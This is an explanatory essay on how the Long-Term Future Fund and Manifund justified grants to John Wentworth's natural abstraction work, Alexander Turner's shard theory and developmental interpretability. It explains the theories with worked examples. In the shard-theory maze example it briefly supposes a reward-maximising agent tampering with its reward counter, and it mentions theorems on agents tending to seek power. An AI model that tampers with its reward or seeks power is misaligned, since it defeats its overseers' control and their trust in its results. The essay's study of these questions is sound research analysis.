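# What small AI safety funders wrote about their grants to natural abstraction, shard theory and developmental interpretability research

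## Who published these grant write-ups, and what do they contain?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Manifund are two small charitable funders that have paid for research on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Much of that research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Both funders gave mainly to individuals and young organisations, and published some of their reasons in write-ups that range from a single line to a page.

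Some of the money went to three research programmes that each rest on a claim about how neural networks learn. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts step by step. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by John Wentworth, is the claim that many different learning systems come to use the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them. If training does not work that way, a network may contain no familiar concepts to find. Shard theory, which Alexander Turner has done much to develop, is the claim that training produces many influences on decisions ("shards"), each triggered by certain contexts, rather than a single goal of maximising reward. Any advice it yields on instilling good values depends on that account of training being right. Developmental interpretability (DevInterp)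 is the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Its proponents rely on singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning in models where many parameter settings give the same behaviour, to identify which changes during training matter.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, which pools donors' money for others to give away. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. When the LTFF announced its closure in 2026, EA Funds reported that the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. That averages roughly $42,000 a grant, about what the fund would pay a junior researcher for six months.

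Its donors ranged from private individuals to large foundations. Open Philanthropy, then the biggest foundation in the field, provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, according to the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues recorded $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The SFF later supported several of the same researchers directly, so its judgment of them is not wholly independent of the fund's.

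The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) relied on part-time managers by design. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that it wanted the judgement of people who spend most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, and that its outgoing lead doubted that full-time grantmaking helps anyone develop deep views. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists the regular managers in spring 2021 as Asya Bergal (the chair, who also worked at Open Philanthropy), Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka, with Daniel Eth, Evan Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen as temporary guests. Gleave and Hubinger also appear as supporters of developmental interpretability on Manifund, which had different procedures from the LTFF.

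One manager investigated each application. The managers then scored it, and the fund paid for proposals whose average score reached a threshold, as Gooen explained in the discussion under Manifund's launch announcement. Managers with a tie to the applicant could recuse themselves. Hubinger, for example, did not vote on the application from Adam Shimi, a researcher he was mentoring.

Fund managers seem to have relied fairly little on explicit cost-effectiveness estimates. In the comments under the 2023 payout report, one manager guessed that colleagues made one for 5–20% of grants. Another preferred a rough comparison, asking whether the same money would do more good spread across several grants that only just deserved funding.

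The fund set the grant amount separately. The manager in charge compared the applicant's budget with about 70% of what that person could earn in industry, and the chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the figure. The size of an LTFF grant therefore mostly reflects the length of the project and the applicant's market salary, and is poor evidence of how highly the managers rated the work.

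### How the payout reports changed

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund made grants in rounds and published a report on each. *August 2019* (2019) describes a round in which the fund took applications for about a month and then made 13 grants totaling $415,697. With a few exceptions, the manager who most favored a grant wrote its summary. The summaries differed a lot in length, partly because some managers had more time than others. Since the writer was usually the grant's advocate, any doubts the writer raised deserve some weight, but a summary may not mention doubts that other managers had.

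The Centre for Effective Altruism had to approve the fund managers' recommendations, and it turned down two that spring. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists both below the grants that were paid out, which totaled $875,150.

The managers were still writing at length in 2021. Gleave's entry on Shimi, who received $60,000, covers Shimi's publications, the mentoring arrangement and the difficulty of doing good research alone. Gleave also describes his main worry, that Shimi's earlier papers on distributed computing had six citations. A few months later, the fund began taking applications all year round and made public reports optional for grantees, who already saw what the managers had written about them before publication.

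Applications then rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The report by Bergal and colleagues covers 327 paid grants worth $12.16 million, from January 2022 to April 2023. It contains fifteen longer write-ups. The other entries give only a name (or "Anonymous"), a one-line summary, an amount and a date. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked that their grants not be reported publicly.

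Some of the one-line summaries are in the first person, such as "Funding to increase my impact as an early-career biosecurity researcher", so the applicants presumably wrote them. These summaries are decent evidence of what the money was for, but almost no evidence of what any manager thought.

### Manifund

Manifund grew out of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. The LTFF had backed Manifold with $200,000 in February 2022. In 2023 Manifund launched a regranting programme, in which a donor provides a budget and a regrantor chosen by Manifund or the donor decides how to spend it. The idea came from the FTX Future Fund, a much larger philanthropic programme that ended when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

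Manifund started with 14 volunteer regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. The budgets totalled about $2 million, of which an anonymous donor had given $1.5 million. Each regrantor could decide on a grant alone, without a vote, and Manifund's staff then checked that the grant was legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission. The organisers expected most grants to take less than two weeks.

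Manifund also had a policy of making its grants public. Its site shows the donor, recipient, amount and purpose of each grant, and the organisers advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. The proposals are public too. In a typical one, for the 2023 developmental interpretability project, the researchers describe their goals, track record, other funding and how the project could do harm. Readers can compare the researchers' claims with the funders' written replies. They can seldom do this with LTFF reports, because the applications stay private.

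Regrantors reply in comments on the same page. Fuller comments have four headings: the main points in favour of the grant, the donor's main reservations, the process for deciding the amount, and conflicts of interest. The reservations heading is probably the most useful to an outsider, because it prompts every regrantor to state doubts, whereas an LTFF manager had to decide to mention them.

Regrantors do not always write that much. By mid-2026 the programme had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, explained one of them, $100,000 to the training organisation Apart Research, in a single sentence. Other grants are listed there with an amount and no comment. In its announcement for 2025, Manifund claimed to provide more detail per grant than any other AI safety grantmaker. That is plausible when compared with the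 LTFF's 2023 report, but less obvious when compared with its 2021 reports.

### The grants to the three programmes

| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Funder | Write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | John Wentworth, tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | $35,000 | LTFF | Reasons in the payout report |
| September 2022 | John Wentworth, applications of natural abstraction | $180,000 | LTFF | One line |
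| September 2022 | Logan Smith, shard theory | $40,000 | LTFF | One line |
| October 2022 | David Udell, research with "Team Shard" | $100,000 | LTFF | One line |
| February 2023 | Liam Carroll, blog posts explaining SLT | $8,000 | LTFF | One line |
| March 2023 | Alexander Turner and team, understanding and controlling a network's decision-influences | $115,411 | LTFF | One line, and a mention in the write-up of April 2023 |
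| April 2023 | Alexander Turner, shard theory and interpretability | $220,000 | LTFF | Long |
| 2023 | Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, first DevInterp project | Several regrants | Manifund | Public comments |
| 2024 | Timaeus, the DevInterp team's research organisation | $80,680 | Manifund | Public comments |

The seven LTFF awards total just under $700,000, or about 2% of everything the fund gave away. Turner's $220,000 had been approved but not yet paid when the report appeared. Timaeus had asked for $670,000, far more than it got, according to its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026).

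Larger grants did not always get longer explanations. Wentworth's $35,000 grant came with published reasons, while his $180,000 grant came with one line. Habryka also used Turner's long write-up to explain several earlier grants Turner had received. The Long-Term Future Fund had paid Turner $30,000 as early as April 2019 for work on other alignment problems, about three years before shard theory had a name.

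### Theory, person and money

A manager who writes "I'm excited about this grant" may believe that the theory behind it is true. For these programmes, that means believing a specific claim about training, such as that different networks converge on the same concepts. The manager may instead believe that the researcher is good and will do something worthwhile even if the present idea fails, or that the grant is better than the next-best use of the money even if the theory is wrong. These beliefs are easy to confuse, but write-ups on other projects show how much they can differ.

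In the 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, Thomas Larsen, another LTFF manager, assessed a $167,480 grant to four researchers who wanted to extend a method for detecting, from a language model's internal activity, whether a statement is true. He deliberately considered whether success would help with alignment separately from how likely this team was to succeed. He was unenthusiastic about the research direction, which he expected to slightly improve monitoring of AI systems but not to provide a full solution. None of the four had an established research record, but they had strong references, including one from Wentworth, and he recommended the grant.

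Hubinger went further in 2021, when he supported a $10,000 grant for Dan Hendrycks to run a competition for better measures of a population's happiness. He described his inside-view case for it (his own assessment, without relying on anyone else's opinion) as "pretty weak". But he was willing to defer to Hendrycks because of his track record, and he thought the possible harm was small. Bergal and colleagues later added that Hendrycks never took up the grant.

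In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Gleave explains his reasoning about extra money for PhD students almost entirely in terms of price and doesn't discuss any theory of learning. He would be very keen to buy an additional hour of a median junior safety researcher's time for $50, mildly in favour at $100 and inclined against at $200. A particular student's record and fit could move those figures up or down by a factor of four.

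A grantmaker can also become less sure of a grant without thinking less of the people it funded. When Linchuan Zhang recommended the LTFF's grant to Manifold in 2022, he was betting on the three founders and explicitly not on play-money prediction markets. By June 2023 he thought the team was performing at or somewhat above expectations, but he was less sure of the grant's value because funding across effective altruism had shrunk and $200,000 could have bought more elsewhere.

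For the three programmes, the most important distinction is between funding a project and believing its theory, because some of the grants paid for tests. Wentworth's $35,000 was for tools to test his hypothesis, and the 2023 DevInterp proposal on Manifund asked for six months' funding to establish whether the programme was viable. An inexpensive test of an unlikely theory can be worth funding if the result would change what other people work on, and a funder already certain that the theory was right or wrong would have had less reason to pay for one. The decision to fund such a project is therefore weak evidence of what the funder believed about the theory. An LTFF score adds little, since it combines the manager's views of the theory, the researcher and the price in a single number.

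## What did the Long-Term Future Fund say when it paid for work on natural abstraction?

The fund gave John Wentworth four grants totaling $445,000 between 2019 and 2024. In their published reasons, the fund's managers wrote mostly about Wentworth himself and far less about whether his natural abstraction hypothesis is true. They gave equally little explanation for the two largest grants, $180,000 in 2022 and $200,000 in 2024.

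### The hypothesis and natural latents

Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the 2021 introduction to the project that the $35,000 grant supported. He first claimed that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, so a few numbers are enough to express it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer who wants to know how the air will push a piston needs little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth also claimed that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of learning systems will come to use approximately the same ones.

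Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Short summaries of the world might exist, and people might use them, while a neural network predicts just as well with different ones. Or different networks might learn the same concepts as each other, but ones that no human has. Wentworth expected the hypothesis to simplify alignment dramatically if it held, but that benefit depends on all of the claims being true.

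Wentworth and David Lorell later gave the idea a more exact form, the natural latent. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, lists a paper by the two of them on latent variables that stay stable across ontologies, which are different ways of dividing up the world. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains what people do observe. Take a system with several parts and call the latent Λ. It is natural if it meets two conditions:

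- Given Λ, the parts are independent. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the others.
- Λ is recoverable from the rest of the system when any one part is missing.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and splits the flips into two halves of 1,000. Each half helps you predict the other, since 700 heads in the first would lead you to expect about 700 in the second. Once you know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first half no longer helps you predict the second, so the bias meets the independence condition.

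We can check the other condition by estimating the bias p from one half alone. The standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/1,000), which is largest for a fair coin, at √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Either half is therefore enough to estimate the bias to within about 1.6 points (one standard error), and you could discard the other half without losing much.

Unlike other summaries of the same flips, the bias contains what the two halves share and very little else. The complete record makes the halves independent only trivially, since it leaves nothing to learn, and nobody could reconstruct it from one half. A quantity that never varies is easy to recover from either half, but knowing it leaves the halves as correlated as before.

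The two conditions also give a reason to expect different learners to agree. Suppose two learners assign the same probabilities to the flips but summarise them differently. One learner's summary, A, makes the two halves independent. The other's summary, B, can be computed exactly from either half. Once A is known, the halves are independent, but the value of B computed from the first half must still always equal the value computed from the second. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so A determines B. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the learners have the same concept under different names.

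The argument is neat but limited. Half the flips give only an approximate bias, so a useful theorem has to allow for errors, and someone has to show that they stay small. The argument also doesn't show that a real network stores what it has learned in natural latents, or that a tree or a person's welfare corresponds to one. Those questions are about the world and about training, so they need experiments.

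The managers who made the early grants had only the looser idea about information at a distance to judge.

| Award | Amount | Purpose | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $30,000 | Theory of abstraction for embedded agency | Two sentences by Habryka |
| April 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test the hypothesis | Four paragraphs by Hubinger |
| Late 2021 | $50,000, referred to a private funder | Six months of general research | Two sentences by Hubinger |
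| September 2022 | $180,000 | One year on applications of natural abstraction | None beyond the purpose |
| January 2024 | $200,000 | One year of further research | None beyond the purpose |

### The grants of 2019 and 2021

The 2019 grant was for a theory of abstraction for embedded agency. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. Because it is smaller than that world, it can't hold a complete model of it and has to work with summaries. A theory of such agents therefore needs to explain which summaries are good.

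Habryka explained the grant in two sentences and did not mention any of this. Wentworth had attended a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, and researchers there were excited about the directions he proposed. Several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. He was also posting often on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss alignment work. Well-regarded people were replying at length, which Habryka named as one of the main reasons for the grant.

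All of this is evidence about Wentworth's standing with other researchers, and it is fairly good evidence because anyone can check comments on a public forum. But a reader could not tell from the two sentences what the theory was, and Habryka stated no doubts about it. The titles in that report were the applicants' own descriptions of their projects, so the phrase "a tight feedback loop" in this grant's title, which refers to feedback from real-world systems, is not the fund's judgement of the method.

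The fund was short of time when Habryka wrote this brief explanation, and he said at the top of the report that he planned to publish fuller reasons within weeks. Even so, he gave more technical detail about another $30,000 grant in the same batch. It went to Daniel Demski, also for theoretical work after attending MIRI's programmes, and Habryka quoted a passage from his application that goes through the steps of the intended proof.

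The fund's enthusiasm was much clearer by spring 2021. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, four of its six managers gave the $35,000 proposal the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score, and one did not score it. Hubinger's explanation of the grant is the only one in which a manager discussed the natural abstraction hypothesis itself.

Hubinger started from an earlier post by Wentworth, "Alignment By Default", which he called his favourite. He read it as arguing that there is a non-negligible chance that human concepts are natural enough for any trained model to use similar ones, and that the model would then be aligned more or less without special effort. On his inside view, he found the new project very exciting. He expected a better understanding of abstraction to help researchers see how models work internally, and he thought that whether the hypothesis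 was true mattered for the whole field's strategy.

By "very exciting", Hubinger seems to have meant that he thought the question was a good one, which doesn't show how likely he thought the hypothesis was. He did not use such language for every project. In the same report, he said he was only moderately excited about one $33,000 project and had mixed feelings about another. But he also called a $2,491 project on the evolution of altruism very exciting on his inside view, even though the fund's managers barely knew the applicant.

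Hubinger also did not address a gap in the argument. A network could have an accurate concept of human welfare, because the concept helps it predict what people do, and still pursue something else. He knew this type of problem well. In his entry on David Reber, who wanted to build a demonstration of a theoretically cautious agent, he warned that designers cannot really control what sort of agent deep learning produces just by adjusting the training process. He did not apply the point to "Alignment By Default", perhaps because he thought "non-negligible chance" already covered it.

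He did not, however, expect Wentworth's analysis to change his mind much about whether alignment would happen by default, even though that was the strategic question that made the work important. He recommended the grant for building tests more because of what the project might reveal about abstraction in general.

The grant also depended on Wentworth's record. Hubinger wrote that he would have supported it even if the current project had not excited him, because researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" that lets them follow their own ideas. He made the same argument in the entry on Reber, based on the record of Reber's collaborator, Michael Cohen. This policy is reasonable, especially in a field where nobody knows which theory is right, but a manager who follows it will fund a proven researcher whether or not their theory is true.

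Hubinger gave an outside view, meaning a judgement based on other people's opinions and past results. He wrote that he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were all very positive about Wentworth's work. He considered MIRI researchers a good group to ask about this type of theory, and they probably were. But Hubinger also worked at MIRI, as did the researchers whose excitement Habryka reported in 2019. Endorsements from colleagues who share an approach to alignment are weaker evidence than the same number from people who disagree about the approach.

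Other managers raised different concerns about independent researchers in that report. Gleave thought it was hard to do good research alone, and the entry on Tegan McCaslin, who forecast AI progress, discusses the danger of a lone researcher losing touch with what the field needs and getting too little feedback. These concerns seem to apply to someone developing his own mathematical theory outside any institution, but Hubinger did not mention them.

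Wentworth was more confident in the hypothesis than the fund was in its write-up. He put the probability that the hypothesis is true, and that the things humans care about are natural abstractions, at about 70%, and later at at least 85%. He was less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction. A network might have the concept of a person, which is something people care about, without a compact concept of what people want for one another. Yet when he introduced the project in 2021, he wrote that the hypothesis was an empirical claim and that the tools for testing it did not exist. His confidence presumably came from conceptual arguments and familiar examples such as the gas.

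Wentworth recalled in his project update that he had given himself six months to work mainly on the hypothesis before stopping to re-evaluate. Hubinger gave no probability of his own and did not describe a result that would count against the hypothesis.

### From testing to applications

When the six months were over, Wentworth described the update as more about his research process than his results. The next award came at about the same time. In their report on grants from late 2021, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues record $50,000 for six months of general research. The fund recommended this grant to a private donor. Its managers had worried that such open-ended work might fall outside what a charity could fund.

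Hubinger wrote that Wentworth's work had consistently impressed him and that Wentworth was experienced enough to choose his own topics. This is the tenure argument again, but this time Hubinger did not discuss abstraction or what the tests had found. In the same report, he stated reservations about larger grants, including those for a fellowship programme whose participants might not stay in AI safety and a professor who had little experience of managing engineers. He could therefore have included serious doubts about Wentworth if he had them.

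The warmest statement about Wentworth's research from that period appears in the fund's explanation of a $45,000 grant to Aysajan Eziz for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth in solving problems that nobody yet understands. Habryka said he had little information about Eziz. He recommended the grant because he thought Wentworth's work was among the most promising alignment research then under way, and he wanted more people working on it. This went further than his comments in 2019, which mainly reported what others thought, but he did not explain what had changed his assessment.

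The $180,000 grant followed in September 2022, which the fund described in one line as a year's stipend for research in applications of natural abstraction. It was the tenth largest grant the fund listed publicly for January 2022 to April 2023, and the fund explained four of the ten largest at length. Bergal and colleagues had said that future reports would probably have one-sentence summaries for most grants and more for larger or particularly interesting ones, so this grant's size alone made it a good candidate for a longer explanation.

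The managers may have thought they had already explained their reasons. When Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, picked out the $50,000 award as one of the most exciting of its round, she referred readers to what the fund had written about Wentworth before. But the purpose of the money had changed. In 2021 Hubinger was defending a grant to find out whether the hypothesis was true. A grant for applications makes more sense if the hypothesis has held up at least in part. A donor might therefore have wanted to know what Wentworth had found so far, but the fund published nothing on it.

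The late 2021 award worked out at $100,000 a year, and a year later Wentworth's stipend was $180,000. Under the fund's usual 70% rule, that stipend implies an industry salary of roughly $257,000, so the increase may reflect only a higher estimate of what he could earn in industry.

By then Wentworth had written down his reasons for working on theory first. In *The Plan* he argued that researchers who repeatedly adjust their methods to improve a measurable proxy for alignment would not get meaningfully closer to a safe advanced AI. He compared them to engineers who try to reach the moon by making gliders fly further. He still expected engineering to be important, but as a way of exposing confusion. He noted that failed attempts to build amplifiers had led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors.

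A funder who accepts this argument may still find it hard to evaluate the researcher after a year, because the easiest things to measure are the ones Wentworth considered misleading. Such a funder would naturally rely on the opinion of trusted colleagues and the quality of earlier writing, which are the kinds of evidence Habryka and Hubinger cited.

Of the grants that the fund listed publicly from January 2022 to early 2024, only Wentworth's have descriptions that mention natural abstraction. Some others went to neighbouring topics. Magdalena Wache received $62,040 in October 2022 to test her fit for theoretical research, and Matthias Georg Mayer received $24,000 in November 2022 to look for ways of framing computational systems that would reveal meaningful concepts. Both later co-wrote a paper on causality between levels of abstraction, which *Natural abstractions* lists among the programme's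 outputs. The fund's only explanation for each grant was a single line. It also paid $316,000 to a training programme in which Wentworth was one of seven mentors, so his influence on the fund's spending went beyond his own stipends.

### The 2023 critique and the largest grant

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed examination of the research. They separated the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from what they called the redundant information hypothesis, a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. Networks could converge on the same concepts even if Wentworth's mathematics described them badly, and the mathematics could be sound but apply to few real systems. Hubinger had been excited about convergence, but none of the fund's managers published an opinion of the mathematics.

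The three also wrote formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results. Chan proved the Telephone theorem, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. As information passes through a long chain of steps, the amount that survives from the start can fall but never rise, and it cannot fall below zero, so it has to level off. What remains in the long run is whatever every further step preserves. In a gas, for example, collisions soon scramble the positions of individual molecules but preserve the total energy. This reasoning is behind the claim that only a short summary matters at a distance.

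Lang proved a more general version of a classical theorem about when a fixed number of statistics can capture everything relevant in a sample of any size. In the simplest case, a coin is flipped any number of times, and the number of heads and the number of flips together contain all the information in the results about the coin's bias.

Chan, Lang and Jenner then criticised the programme's progress so far, its relevance to alignment and its methods. The fund's managers had written least about these subjects. They cited good posts as a record of progress, but did not compare the state of the theory with what Wentworth had set out to show. Hubinger did discuss relevance, and was hopeful about it. The tenure argument is a reason to leave methods to the researcher.

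The critique counts against reading the fund's support as a judgment that the research was going well. Two years after Hubinger's write-up, and after the $180,000 grant, outsiders were still putting basic results into rigorous form. Wentworth might have answered that formal polish is a poor measure of understanding, which would fit his argument in *The Plan*, but a funder would still face the same difficulty. The critique does not refute the hypothesis, and people who spend time proving a theory's theorems evidently don't regard it as worthless. Lang later co-wrote the paper on levels of abstraction with Mayer and Wache.

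Wentworth nevertheless received his largest grant from the LTFF in January 2024. The payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang and colleagues, lists $200,000 for another year of research into natural abstractions. Only two of the publicly listed grants in that period were larger. The report doesn't explain any of these three grants, but it includes several paragraphs about a $1,500 grant for computing time. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote the longer entries, chose grants that seemed interesting and covered a wide range of the fund's work, and warned readers that these grants were not typical.

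The award is still evidence that the managers thought well of supporting Wentworth, because the fund had become much harder to get money from. It accepted 54% of the applications it considered seriously in late 2021, but only about 24% in 2023–24. At the end of 2022, the managers had also raised their threshold to a level at which they would have turned down 28% of their earlier grants from that year. They approved Wentworth's application anyway, and paid him at twice the annual rate of 2021.

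The fund's team was also well placed to know the objections. By early 2024 it included Chan, a part-time guest manager who had proved one of Wentworth's theorems and publicly criticised his methods. Chan also co-wrote the payout report that lists the grant. The fund did not publish whether he took part in the decision or what he thought of it, which would be more informative than anything in the 2019 or 2021 write-ups.

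On 30 December 2023, Wentworth published *The Plan − 2023 Version*, in which he described his "median happy trajectory". The phrase refers to a middling case among the futures that go well, and doesn't imply that things will probably go well. In this case, researchers would first clear up enough confusion about agency and abstraction to make interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, work reliably. They would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a suitable goal and redirect the AI's own planning process towards it.

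He added that he was not really trying to make this particular plan happen. He thought about many possible routes and worked on obstacles that seemed likely to block most of them. Hubinger had made a similar case in 2021, arguing that understanding abstraction would be useful even if the project revealed little about alignment by default. Neither funder nor researcher thought the money would be wasted if the most ambitious version failed.

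The description of the $200,000 grant closely matches the 2023 plan, including the redirection of planning processes inside machine-learning systems. This is unsurprising because applicants usually write these descriptions, as Zhang and colleagues confirm. According to the description, Wentworth would use products as a "feedback mechanism" to connect theory with practice. He had also promised a tight feedback loop with real-world systems in 2019. A donor would want to know whether the first loop had worked and why he now needed a different one, but no manager published anything about this in the intervening years.

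## What did funders say when they paid for work on shard theory?

The Long-Term Future Fund's largest grant for shard theory went to Alexander Turner in 2023. Oliver Habryka, who recommended it, disagreed with Turner's research direction. He still thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years, because Turner had got more out of that direction than Habryka expected. On Manifund, two regrantors backed a project that used a method from Turner's group, and the one who gave reasons called the grant mostly a bet on the people.

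### From rewards to shards

Shard theory is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Pope, Turner and colleagues set out the programme in a series of essays, *Shard Theory* (2022). *Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022) describes the programme's aim as explaining how the values an agent learns depend on the rewards it gets in training.

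The theory is also meant to apply to people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, uses the example of someone whose friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke.

Turner and Quintin Pope's main example is a baby who drinks juice. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever the baby's brain was doing just before, such as reaching for a pouch in plain view. At first this is only a reflex. Once the baby has a rough model of the room, she may turn round to get a pouch behind her, and the next reward strengthens that too. Turner and Pope call the resulting set of influences a juice shard. It is most active in situations like those where it formed. Because it formed around the baby's idea of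 juice, it steers her toward plans that lead to juice rather than plans that lead to reward by some other route.

Several shards can be active at once, each bidding for the plans it favours. *Shard Theory*, an introduction on LessWrong, the forum that carried most of these essays, says some shards may be sophisticated enough to negotiate with each other. That might explain why people act against their own better judgement.

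A maze example shows how this differs from the picture of an agent that maximises reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top right corner of every training maze. At a junction, the agent can go left or right. One computation inside it pushes the agent towards the cheese with strength c, and another pushes it towards the top right corner with strength k. The agent adds these influences to get a score z, and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

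In training, both computations make going right more likely, so z = c + k. Each time the agent goes right and is rewarded, a standard learning rule increases both strengths by η × R × (1 − p), where η sets the speed of learning, R is the reward, and p is the probability the agent gave to going right. If both strengths start at zero and training stops when each reaches 1.5, then z is 3 and the agent goes right about 95% of the time.

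If the cheese is on the left instead, the two influences cancel out, z is 0, and the agent goes left half the time. If the cheese is also far away and the cheese computation is only a third as active, z is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the agent heads for the empty corner about 73% of the time. An agent that understood where the reward came from and wanted to maximise it would go to the cheese in both cases. If it could reach the counter that records its reward, it would go there and change the number.

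In this example, the reward R appears in the rule that changes the agent, but not in the score the agent uses to choose. This is the central point of Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target". The example assumes that the agent has no third computation that predicts reward directly. Such a computation would also have favoured going right, and training would have strengthened it too. Shard theory's proponents and critics disagree mainly about whether training produces such a computation.

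### The grant before the theory

The fund first supported Turner in April 2019, when he was a third-year PhD student in computer science supporting himself as a teaching assistant. He asked for one or more terms of funding so he could spend more time on alignment, and received $30,000. He had been working on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from changing the world much more than its task requires. His application mentioned an agent whose goal is to make paperclips and which, with the right limit on its impact, would make only a few thousand.

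In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on that round, Habryka praised how Turner had taught himself the subject. Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks, posted reviews of them and asked what to read next. He had started on important problems long before finishing the usual background reading. He had quickly made new contributions on impact measures and collaborated with DeepMind's safety team by writing up his ideas clearly and getting early feedback.

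Habryka was much less positive about the research itself. He thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment, and other researchers he had talked to agreed. He worried that the grant might draw attention away from better approaches and bring dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of how Turner worked, not of his research direction.

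Some researchers whose judgement Habryka trusted were excited about impact measures. He said that without their enthusiasm he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not as much money. He did not think he spent enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view. The grant is therefore no evidence about shard theory, but it is a useful comparison because Habryka later assessed Turner again.

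### Turner's group in 2022 and early 2023

The fund was probably already paying part of Turner's income when he and Pope published the main essay on shard theory on 4 September 2022. It gave him $31,500 that year to supplement a year-long research fellowship at CHAI. By the end of October, it had also awarded $140,000 to two people who worked on the theory with him.

Logan Smith, a co-author of the essays, received $40,000 for six months to study how external rewards form values inside an agent. Udell received $100,000 for a year of conceptual research and "alignment distillation" (explaining existing research more clearly) with Team Shard. The group had formed in SERI MATS, the training programme where Udell had written his overview with Wentworth as his mentor. The 2023 payout report by Bergal and colleagues gives no reasons for either grant.

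The group's $115,411 grant followed in March 2023. Its one-line description is about "writing new motivations" into a network by controlling its "internal decision-influences", which is close to the theory's own definition of a shard. Habryka later described the same grant in terms that didn't depend on shard theory, as money for the team's post on steering vectors. He said it covered payments to five team members, travel and office space.

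To make a steering vector, researchers run a network on two inputs that differ in some respect, record its internal activity each time and subtract one record from the other. They then multiply the difference by a chosen number and add it to the network's activity on a new input. The group used this method to push a maze-solving agent towards the top right of its maze, and to change what a language model wrote. In the maze example above, adding 2 to the corner computation's contribution would raise the chance of going right from 50% to about 88%.

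Steering works without retraining, so it could be useful even if shard theory is wrong. Successful steering would fit the theory's claim that a network contains separate influences on its decisions. But researchers might also be able to steer a network that pursues a single goal by changing its internal representation of where the goal is. Steering also doesn't show that rewards created the influences. That is the part of the theory people would use to work out how to train a safe system.

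### The $220,000 write-up

Habryka's longest published explanation of his support for Turner accompanies the April 2023 grant, a year's stipend for shard theory and for interpretability research on reinforcement learning. In it he also explained the earlier grants, which he called pretty similar. His list of grants starts in 2020, so it omits a $30,000 grant from 2019. Including that grant, the fund's six awards to Turner and his team total about $457,000, slightly more than it gave Wentworth.

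Habryka wrote that he disagreed pretty strongly, on his inside view, with the direction Turner had taken for most of his career, and that he was "not that excited" about shard theory. He didn't explain what he thought was wrong with shard theory. He was more specific about Turner's earlier theorems on power-seeking, which give conditions under which agents with many different goals would tend to seek power. He thought the theorems were worth having, but regretted their formal academic presentation because it had led people to overestimate how much they proved. Turner seemed to regret this too.

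In favour of the grant, Habryka said that Turner did high-quality work within the directions he chose and often contributed usefully to online discussions and private conversations. Habryka also said that Turner's approach, which Habryka often thought would be fruitless, had produced more interesting insight than he expected. Habryka thought it was especially important to reward work that showed him to be at least partly wrong.

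This reason has some merit, because a funder who only pays for research they already believe in will seldom find out that they were mistaken. But the argument depends on what Turner's work had shown, and Habryka said he didn't have the space or time to explain that in depth. The only recent result he discussed was steering vectors, which he called an obvious thing to try that might help, and he wanted many more people to work on them. That is a good reason to fund steering research but a weak one for funding shard theory.

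In the same report, fund manager Thomas Larsen recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom, who had identified some of the internal mechanisms of a small model trained on a simple reinforcement-learning task. Larsen said Bloom's write-up had changed what he expected reinforcement learning to produce inside a network, and he singled out the directions Bloom had found that represented preferences. He did not mention shard theory, but findings like this could count for or against it.

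Habryka relied much more on his own judgement of Turner than he had in 2019, and no longer cited other researchers' enthusiasm. He had followed Turner's work for years and had formed a high opinion of it, despite disagreeing with its direction. He still relied mainly on references for other people, such as Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical research he had engaged with relatively little.

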